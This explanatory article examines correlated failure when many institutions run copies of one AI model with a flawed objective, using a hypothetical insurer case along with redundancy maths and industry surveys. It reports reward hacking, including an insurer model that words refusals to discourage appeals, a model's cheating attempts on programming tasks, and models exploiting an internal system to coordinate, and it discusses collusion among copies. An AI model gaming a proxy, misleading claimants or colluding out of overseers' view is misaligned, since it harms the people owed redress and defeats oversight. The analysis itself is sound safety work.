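# Correlated failure when many copies of one AI model share the same flawed objective

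## What does it mean for many copies of one AI model to share a flawed objective?

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples and feedback instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. So a few companies build such models and a great many institutions run them. If a model has learned to pursue something a little different from what its developers wanted, every institution that runs it takes on the same mistake. Their failures then coincide more often than they would if the institutions erred independently, which is called correlated failure. This matters because a backup or a second opinion protects people only to the extent that it doesn't share the mistake it is supposed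 to catch.

### How a model comes to have an objective

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't prepare it for a particular use. Post-training does that, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

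A model's objective is what the trained model in effect pursues, whatever its developers intended. Nobody writes this objective into the weights. Training produces a model that behaves, over a wide range of situations, as though it were pursuing a goal. Calling that goal an objective does not imply that the model has wishes or awareness.

Developers can seldom score the thing they care about, so they score a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the usual ones: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing automated tests for working code. A specification flaw is a gap between the real goal and the proxy, instruction or reward that developers used to express it. Training tends to produce behaviour that exploits such gaps, because that behaviour scores well. In one of Rogero's examples, a simulated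 claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which looked like grabbing to the human observer. Such flaws can also arise without rewards. Researchers who trained a model on labelled chest scans to spot pneumonia found that it had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with a lot of pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in a commercial product. The company had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets its staff audited, that signal tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins, which nobody had asked for. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. During training, the mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples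 without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it. Users complained about the chatbot's manner and employees noticed the creatures, but no drop in test scores pointed to the cause. It was lucky that the flaw was noticed this way, and a habit that pleased users but harmed other people might have lasted much longer.

### Copies and derivatives

A finished model is, in practice, a file of weights, and a copy is a deployment that runs the same weights as another. Many institutions never hold the file. They send requests to the developer's servers, sometimes through a product that carries a third company's name, so two institutions can be running copies without knowing it. Bengio and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that one firm designs and another firm's model powers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that easy duplication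 lets developers spread the cost of training over millions of instances, which gives them a strong commercial incentive to run copies.

A flaw in the specified objective affects the weights the model learns, so every copy of those weights departs from the real goal in exactly the same way. By contrast, if 1,000 human claims handlers took the same bad training course, some would forget it and a few would object.

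A derivative is a model adapted from another, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of data. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher"; Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A derivative's weights differ from the original's, so it may or may not keep the flaw. The goblins show one way a habit can spread. Model-written answers containing them got into the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and that model mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality.

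### A thousand insurers

Suppose that 1,000 insurers use one model to decide claims and write to the claimants. The model's developer wanted fair decisions, clearly explained. Fairness is hard to score, so the developer rewarded the model for drawing few appeals, which are easy to count. This is a reasonable proxy, because people appeal when they think a refusal is wrong, and a model that made fewer wrong refusals would draw fewer appeals.

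There are two ways to get there, though. Write *W* for the number of claims that an insurer wrongly refuses in a year, and *q* for the share of those claimants who appeal. Leaving aside appeals from people whose claims really were bad, the number of appeals is

*A* = *W* × *q*

and the reward goes up when *A* goes down, whichever factor brought it down. Say that *W* was 200 and *q* was one half when people wrote the letters, which makes 100 appeals a year. A model that judged claims more carefully might cut *W* to 40 and leave *q* alone, for 20 appeals. A model that left *W* at 200 and worded its refusals so that one person in ten appealed would also show 20 appeals, and would earn the same reward.

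Training favours whichever skill is easier to learn, and wording a letter is probably easier than judging a disputed roof claim, so this model learns wording. Its letters are polite and contain nothing false, but they open with an account of how thorough the review was and mention the right of appeal only in a subordinate clause near the end. At each insurer, appeals fall by 80%, the cost of handling them falls too, and the managers are pleased. If every appeal from a wrongly refused claimant succeeds, the number of people at each insurer who go without money they are owed rises from 100 to 180 a year. Across 1,000 insurers, that is 80,000 more people a year.

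A manager or regulator would normally notice a problem like this from a rise in appeals. If an ordinary bug made the model misread dates and refuse valid claims as late, all 1,000 insurers would still fail together, but appeals would climb everywhere and somebody would investigate. With the flawed objective, the reward has pushed appeals down, so they get no such warning. An insurer that checks its appeals against the industry average will find nothing odd either, since the average has fallen by just as much.

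### One disposition, many different letters

This does not require 1,000 identical letters. A language model writes by drawing each word at random from weighted possibilities, so the same request can produce different text on different runs. The insurers also feed in different claims, policies and house instructions. The copies share a disposition, which is a tendency to produce a certain kind of output in a certain kind of situation.

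The goblin figures show how much the situation matters. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Chance matters as well. Rogero cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks. In the other 20% or so, the model did not try to cheat, although its weights were the same.

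This randomness offers little protection. Suppose each of an insurer's 200 wrongly refused claimants appeals with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. The expected number of appeals is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. About 95% of the insurers would see between 12 and 28 appeals a year, and none of the thousand would come near the old figure of 100. The variation from letter to letter averages out, so the annual total reflects the underlying tendency. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates random sampling, along with mixtures of models, as a way to get more varied output without training several models. For the insurers, sampling alone would vary the phrasing of the letters but not their discouraging message.

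### Outages, cascades and collusion

Several quite different events could leave 1,000 insurers in trouble in the same week, and the remedy for one may be useless against another.

In a correlated failure, the copies have the same flaw and meet the same trigger, which is the input, update or change of circumstances that turns a latent flaw into a failure. For example, a storm might flood a region where the policies are vague about water that comes up through the drains. Every copy would refuse the doubtful claims and talk the claimants out of appealing, without having had any contact with the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes "monoculture collapse", which comes from building several AI agents on the same or similar models, from "conformity bias", which comes from agents influencing each other while they interact.

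In a cascade, failure spreads through contact between parties, even if they have little else in common. For example, one insurer misprices its policies and fails. Its reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, absorbs the loss and raises its prices, and a second insurer with entirely different software cannot pay them. People in finance have mostly used "systemic risk" to mean this kind of cascade. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, quote a definition built on "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". Cutting a link in the chain stops a cascade, but it doesn't fix a flaw that every copy of a model already has.

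Errors can also cascade from one copy to the next, which is partly why people confuse cascading failure with correlated failure. Hammond and colleagues had one model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, each time starting from its previous version. At first the model could correctly answer about 96% of a set of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite the figure was below 60%. Accuracy fell because each rewrite inherited the errors of the one before. Eight copies that each rewrote the original article once would have had no earlier errors to build on, though they might well have made similar ones.

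Copies coordinate when they communicate and act on what they exchange. Rogero describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, at first to pass messages and coordinate. The insurers' copies would be coordinating if they exchanged messages about how to spread refusals so that no single insurer stood out. In the invented case they don't, and an investigator who searched the logs would find no messages between them. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with the same training might be able to collude, or might fail in correlated ways. In practice, the two could be hard to tell apart from outside.

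A provider outage also makes many copies fail at once, but the cause is dependence on one supplier, not a flawed objective. If the developer's servers go down, 1,000 insurers cannot process claims, everybody knows within the hour, and work resumes once the servers are back. Hacker and colleagues classify any failure of a single, widely adopted model under "single-model systemic risks", which covers both a single point of failure and a model whose biased outputs spread through hiring and lending. That category may suit a regulator who wants to know which suppliers to watch, but it groups a failure that everyone notices with one that can continue unnoticed for years.

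*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) lists three hazards of similar agents: they respond in step to common information, pass shared errors through a network, and oversee one another poorly. A single incident can involve all three.

### Where the concern got its name

The term "algorithmic monoculture" borrows from farming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use it for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They describe the worry that this reliance allows "correlated failures" when the algorithm meets adverse conditions, though their own result is that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock. They note that the comparison with a crop that one pathogen can wipe out was already well established in computer security, and that legal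 scholars had applied it to credit scoring after the financial crisis. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with extending the concern in 2022 to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against condemning monoculture based on a quick analogy with agriculture.

In their survey of the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, under the heading "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures", Hammond and colleagues argue that many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, because only well-resourced organisations can train the most advanced ones. They acknowledge in a footnote that new developers had very recently produced cheaper models of the first rank. The few models in wide use become critical nodes in a network, with far more depending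 on them than on anything else. The agents built on them also share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing, which is the problem in the insurers' case. Hammond and colleagues add that different models could share these flaws too, because developers train them on much the same data and increasingly on text that other models wrote. They infer all this from the structure of the industry, and the passage gives no count of how often agents on one model fail together. They suggest using a wider range of agents and underlying models, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and introducing new technologies and model updates gradually.

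## How does a shared flaw defeat backups and second opinions?

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence because its guidance system failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two guidance units with identical hardware and software. One supplied the main computer with measurements of the rocket's angle and movement, and the other ran alongside as a backup, ready to take over. The backup failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the computer had no working unit to switch to.

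Both units had failed while converting a number, related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the flaw caused no harm for years because the rocket never gained horizontal velocity fast enough in its first 40 seconds to exceed the limit. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, which pushed the number over the limit. The calculation served no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off, but the project had kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

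The oversized number led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software error. This rule is sensible if the error comes from a random hardware fault, since the other unit probably doesn't have the same fault. The board traced the rule to a "culture" in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Here the error was in the design, which both units shared, so both shut down even though their hardware was healthy. The active one sent out diagnostic data as it failed, the main computer treated this as flight data, and the nozzles swung over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

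The tests missed the flaw because they relied on the same assumption. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, and engineers used a software stand-in for the units in the full flight simulations. The board concluded that simulations with the real units could have revealed the problem. A flawed objective comes from training rather than from a programming error like this one, but an identical backup protects against it no better.

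### Why multiplying the odds goes wrong

The usual argument for backups relies on multiplying failure probabilities. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. Two such parts have a 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.00000001, chance of both failing. Engineers depend on this arithmetic because they cannot observe such rare events in a laboratory. The US aviation regulator expects a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours. But the multiplication is valid only if the failure of one part does not change the chance that the other fails.

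Suppose that three checkers read the same insurance decisions and each misses 1% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Nuclear engineers led the work on it, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline to 1975. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that every component in the group fails when that cause occurs. If *q* is the chance that one checker misses an error, then

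*P*(all three miss) ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

which is about one in a thousand. The three checkers together are a thousand times less reliable than the multiplication suggested, even though nine tenths of each checker's misses are still independent. Adding more of them hardly helps:

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
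| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding checkers can never bring the joint miss rate below β*q*. Even if only one miss in 10,000 had a common cause, the chance that all three checkers missed an error would be double what it would be if their misses were independent.

A β of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a single figure for a model would probably be misleading. Some of an AI checker's misses come from random sampling, and β for those could be close to zero. Others come from what the model learned in training. If it learned to approve any politely worded refusal, three copies of it will tend to miss the same bad refusals, and β for those misses could be close to one.

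Components can also fail from a shared cause without being alike. Downer describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines that ran independently in flight failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three without the rings that prevent leaks.

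Engineers try to reduce β through design diversity, for example by having separate teams build components that do the same job in different ways. Downer reports that in experiments this made systems safer than identical backups did, but less safe than independent ones would have. John Knight and Nancy Leveson likewise found that separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance. This happens partly because designers with similar training and specifications tend to produce similar designs.

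### A thousand judges who count as five

Checkers look for errors, but institutions also ask for several opinions in order to average them. Suppose that *n* assessors each estimate the cost of repairing a roof. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², which measures how widely the errors scatter, and the errors of any two assessors have correlation *r*. A correlation of zero means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of one that they rise and fall in exact step. The variance of the average estimate is

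σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If *r* is zero, this is σ²/*n*, so the average becomes steadily more accurate as more assessors join. To find the number of independent assessors who would do equally well, set the expression equal to σ²/*m* and solve for *m*:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

This is the effective number of independent judgements. For 1,000 assessors with a correlation *r* of 0.2, it is 1,000 / 200.8, or about five. The first ten assessors count as 3.6, so the other 990 add only 1.4. However many assessors there are, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is five here and falls to one when the correlation is one.

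The formula also allows a fairer comparison between AI models and the people they replace. Human assessors aren't independent either, because they attend the same courses and look up prices in the same guides. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, replacing them with copies of one model whose errors were perfectly correlated would reduce about five effective opinions to one. That loss is much smaller than the fall from 1,000 to one that would occur if the human assessors were independent.

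### Five opinions, or one opinion five times

For yes-or-no decisions, people often take a vote. Downer credits the mathematician John von Neumann with bringing this idea into reliability engineering in 1956. Von Neumann was trying to build dependable computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, and proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. This can work if the machines' faults are random, because a tube burning out in one machine doesn't make a tube in another more likely to burn out.

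Suppose that five judges decide whether a refusal was fair, and that each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all five are right, if exactly four are (which can happen in five ways), or if exactly three are (which can happen in ten):

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 ≈ 0.94

If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 94% of the time. Five identical copies of one model all give the same answer, so a majority vote among them is still right only 80% of the time.

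A manager who is used to human panels could also easily mistake agreement among copies for strong evidence. When five independent judges who are each wrong in one case out of five all agree, their answer is wrong only about once in 1,000 cases. Perfect copies with the same error rate always agree, so their shared answer is still wrong in one case out of five.

A vote can lose most of its value even when the judges aren't copies of one another. Suppose five judges vote on a set of claims. Three quarters of the claims are ordinary, and each judge decides 95% of them correctly. The rest concern water that came up through the drains, and each judge decides only 35% of those correctly. Each judge is therefore right 80% of the time overall. Suppose too that the judges' errors are independent within each kind of claim. The majority is then right on 99.9% of the ordinary claims. It is right on only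 about 24% of the drain claims, because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on those, and taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer even more likely. Overall, the majority is right about 81% of the time, so using five judges instead of one improves accuracy by about one percentage point.

The same thing happens if an insurer puts one question to one model five times and takes the most common answer. Random sampling makes the answers vary, and voting removes some occasional errors. But if the model refuses valid drain claims more often than not, voting will lead to more wrongful refusals than taking a single answer would. Downer gives a mechanical equivalent in which a 20-pound swan will strain all engines built to swallow birds of less than 4 pounds, whatever their design.

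### What correlation leaves unchanged

Suppose 1,000 institutions each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. The expected number of failures is ten a year, whether or not the failures are correlated, because expected values add. Correlation changes how the failures are spread over time. If they are independent, the yearly number of failures has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and nearly every year has between 4 and 16 failures. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 institutions fail together in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other years.

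Now suppose specialists can repair 50 institutions a year. If failures are independent, the chance that more than 50 institutions fail in one year is less than one in a billion billion, so every institution that fails can expect prompt help. If failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 1%, and when it happens 950 institutions have to wait. That averages to 9.5 institutions a year without timely repair, out of an average of ten that fail. If a tenth of each institution's risk came from a common cause, as in the beta-factor model, the chance of exceeding the repair capacity would be about 0.1%.

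Correlation therefore matters where harm grows faster than the number of failures. If each failure cost one million dollars and did no further damage, the expected cost would be ten million dollars a year whether the failures were independent or perfectly correlated. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm would be about 90 times as great under perfect correlation as under independence. A shortage of repair staff makes harm grow faster than the number of failures. So does a shortage of alternatives, since customers can move away from ten failed insurers but have nowhere to go if every insurer fails. Correlation can also lower the total cost. If the main expense were working out a repair that then served every institution, it would be cheaper for all of them to fail together.

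A correlated system can also look safer than it is. A regulator overseeing independent institutions would almost certainly see at least one failure every year, but if the institutions were perfect copies, the regulator would have an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 20 years. Somebody who judged the two systems by their records would probably prefer the copies, even though they would all fail together.

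Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this point for a fleet of AI agents built on one foundation model. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst slice of outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. In the example here, independent institutions would average about 19 failures in those worst years, or 2% of the 1,000. With 100,000 institutions, the share would drop to about 1.1%, because bad luck averages out in a larger group. With perfect copies, it would be 100% at any size. Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared model keeps the expected shortfall above a floor however large the fleet grows. They conclude that limiting dependence on any one model beforehand lowers the floor, while monitoring cannot remove it. Experimenters have also measured a risk floor among AI traders. Nagaraj and Lee's paper is preliminary and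 its numbers are illustrative. The proof assumes that the shared model exposes the whole fleet to a common shock, so regulators cannot use it to estimate how often such shocks will come.

### Second opinions, appeals, auditors and competitors

Organisations use people as backups in much the same way. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between public agencies, which reformers usually wanted to cut as waste, could make government more reliable, just as duplicate parts do for a machine. As with machines, this works only to the extent that the agencies make different mistakes.

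People are unusually good backups for some jobs. Downer notes that they can respond creatively to failures that no designer foresaw, as the astronauts did on Apollo 13. They are much worse at watching a stable system for very rare faults, which is boring and gives them little practice at stepping in. Reviewing an AI model's decisions is this second kind of job if the model is nearly always right.

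In the earlier example, 1,000 insurers share a model that learned to reduce appeals by wording its refusals discouragingly. A homeowner whose claim is refused might pay an adviser for a second opinion, but if the adviser's firm runs the same model, she will probably get the same opinion. A human reviewer at the insurer is more likely to catch a mistake, but if he reads the model's summary of the claim and never opens the photographs, he will miss whatever the summary leaves out. Downer describes a stronger arrangement called functional diversity, in which the components use different inputs. US Navy navigators, for example, compare a position from satellites with one from bearings on known landmarks. The equivalent for a roof claim is to have someone inspect the roof in person.

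An appeal also helps only if the claimant makes one. Every backup needs something to bring it into use, and Downer points out that engineers cannot keep duplicating this mechanism, because each duplicate would need a mechanism of its own. On Ariane 5, the main computer was supposed to detect a failure and switch units. At the insurers, the claimant has to detect the failure, and she relies on a letter that the flawed model wrote. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 200 people whose claims an insurer wrongly refused appealed. Even if a panel of human experts decided every appeal correctly, the other 180 would not get their money.

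Auditors can avoid this trap only if they don't rely on the proxy. An auditor who judges an insurer by its appeal rate will see an 80% improvement. One who picks refusals at random and investigates them from scratch can find wrong ones even if nobody complains. If one refusal in ten were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain five wrong ones on average, and the chance that it contained none would be about 0.5%. People presumably use appeal rates instead because investigating refusals is slower and more expensive.

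Switching to a competitor helps only if the competitor uses a different model. If 80% of insurers ran the same model, a dissatisfied customer who chose a new insurer at random would have an 80% chance of getting that model again. After three moves, there would still be a 51% chance that every insurer she had tried used it. The insurers would feel little pressure to improve, because each would gain other insurers' unhappy customers while it lost its own. The remaining 20% of insurers could attract these customers only if people could tell that those insurers made better decisions.

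### Do more checkers help?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warns against treating extra people as an automatic remedy. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities, but Sagan describes how extra guards could increase the danger. One of them might be working with the attackers and could defeat all the others at once. Each guard might make less effort because colleagues were there, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers might also feel safer and take bigger risks.

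Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards are not like independent machine parts, but shows how much depends on the assumed size of these effects. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then never becomes useless, and its peak effectiveness is higher than in Sagan's version. With a cut of 5%, the force quickly becomes almost 100% effective as it grows. Bunn adds that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and that one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. No public data showed how strong Sagan's effects were.

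Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them. In the simulation, common-mode error could make the system less secure as it grew. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are coherent but not how real guards behave.

Shirking could easily affect the insurers. A reviewer who knows that an AI model and two colleagues have already approved a decision may only glance at it, so the supposedly independent check ends up depending on the model. Adding checkers can also add ways to cause damage. Downer imagines an aeroplane that can fly on one engine, with engines that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines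 increase the risk of an explosion more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. An AI reviewer that can freeze payments on its own authority adds a similar risk, because it could freeze them wrongly.

Bunn's answer to the missing data was exercises in which mock attackers try to get past real guards. The insurers could do something similar by planting wrong refusals among the real ones and counting how many get past every reviewer. Confirming a joint miss rate of one in a million this way would require millions of planted errors. But a rate of one in a thousand would be easy to detect, because 5,000 planted errors would reveal at least one joint miss more than 99% of the time. The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thinks to plant, however, and even a planned test may be dropped. The Ariane 5 project had planned to include the real guidance units in its flight simulations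 but decided in 1992 to leave them out, partly because it considered them fully qualified already.

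## How alike are the AI models that institutions use?

The 1,000 insurers in the running example all run one model. Evidence about real institutions mostly concerns who supplies their models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Three quarters of the firms and 95% of the insurers were already using AI. Outside companies supplied a third of all the uses, up from 17% in 2022. The survey also asked each firm to list its top three model suppliers. The three most common suppliers made up 44% of all the names listed, up from 18% in 2022.

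The next survey, in 2026, covered 196 firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the three largest companies selling access to models over the internet had 54% of the reported supplier relationships. Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems, and 53% of those that firms considered most important. Part of the apparent rise may come from which firms replied. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises care in comparing the two surveys because both the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed.

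In a global survey reported in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of participating financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's (many used more than one supplier). Two of these firms picked at random would have a 58% chance of both using OpenAI for something. Among the regulators surveyed, 48% also used OpenAI, so a regulator and the firm it supervises may depend on the same supplier. Beyond finance, Bengio and colleagues say that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but that total doesn't show how many of them use the same model.

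### One supplier can sell many models

These percentages don't measure how many institutions run identical weights. A supplier usually sells several models, so two of its customers may be using different ones. In the lists of suppliers, a model that drafts meeting notes also counts as much as one that decides claims. Foundation models made up only 17% of the uses in the 2024 survey, while 32% relied on gradient boosting, an older method that combines many small decision trees and that a firm can train on its own records. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported.

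Counting suppliers can also make institutions look more varied than they are, because two suppliers may sell the same weights under different names. Suppose the three largest suppliers each have 18% of the relationships, which gives the 54% in the 2026 survey, and the rest go to suppliers too small to matter here. The chance that two relationships picked at random involve the same supplier is then 3 × 0.18², or about 10%. Given the same survey result, the chance that they share weights could be only about 2%, if each supplier's customers divide evenly among four models, or 0.54², about 29%, if two of the three suppliers resell the third's only model.

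Many firms could not tell how alike institutions' AI models were by looking at their own systems. In the 2024 survey, 46% said that they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. Firms also expected the risk from "hidden" models, embedded in other products, to be among the fastest growing. In 2025, the Bank of England and the FCA set up a group of firms and officials that is now studying concentration among model suppliers.

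### Wrong answers in common

An institution might try to avoid correlated failure by buying its backup model from a different company, but how much this helps depends on how different the companies' models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards that test models with multiple-choice questions. The one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For the third set, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, for 1,800 ratings per model.

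Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They measured error agreement, which is how often the two models picked the same wrong answer. A HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, random picking would produce 12.7% agreement, and the average was 42.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picking would predict.

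On HELM, error agreement was only about 0.02 higher for two models from the same company than for two otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more. The researchers' estimates imply an error agreement of about 0.74 for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 0.52 for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

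The more accurate pair of models still fails together less often, even though its errors agree more. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 74% of the time. They can then share a wrong answer on at most 7.4% of questions. If two models are each wrong on 40% of questions, independently of each other, and give the same wrong answer 52% of the time when both are wrong, they would share a wrong answer on 8.3%. But the second model in the accurate pair adds less protection than its separate brand and high score suggest.

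Models sold by different companies can make almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A firm that paid for both so it could use one to check the other would have gained almost no independent check.

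Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge model answers 80% of the questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on the 20% that the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, the judge marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers as correct, raising its score from 60% to 72%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong whenever they had answered the question wrong themselves.

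### Twenty employers and one pile of CVs

Kim and colleagues used their CV ratings to simulate a job market. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If all 20 used one model, they would produce the same ranking, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

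That result is much closer to the outcome with random rankings than to the one with a single model, so variety helped a good deal. It also isn't clear how many of the 20% should have got an interview. Some may have been poor candidates whom 20 careful human recruiters would also have turned down.

Missing every interview is also different from staying out of work. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so the number of jobs didn't depend on which models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to be hired than when the firms used a mixture. But those who were hired got jobs they liked better, because an applicant whom one firm wanted usually had many other offers to choose from. The firms did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies, even though those models were more alike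 than a random selection, apparently because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Forecasts and open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, since institutions also want forecasts. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events in 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions had already been resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some outcomes might have been in the training data, but removing the 154 most suspicious questions left the figure almost unchanged, at 0.78. By the formula for the effective number of judgements, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that they are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

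The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters choose probabilities at random between 0 and 1 without even reading the questions. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then

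(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would have a correlation almost as high as the three models' 0.77, so that figure can't show how much the models' forecasts had in common. The forecasts were far more accurate than random numbers, so they weren't unrelated guesses. The CV ratings have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from each model's rating, so any quirk in the human's judgement would make the models' errors look alike.

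All three models' forecasts erred in the same direction. They leaned too far towards predicting that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may have learned this bias from people. Their average errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, though five topics are too few to establish where the bias came from. If the models did learn it from people, replacing them with people would not entirely remove it.

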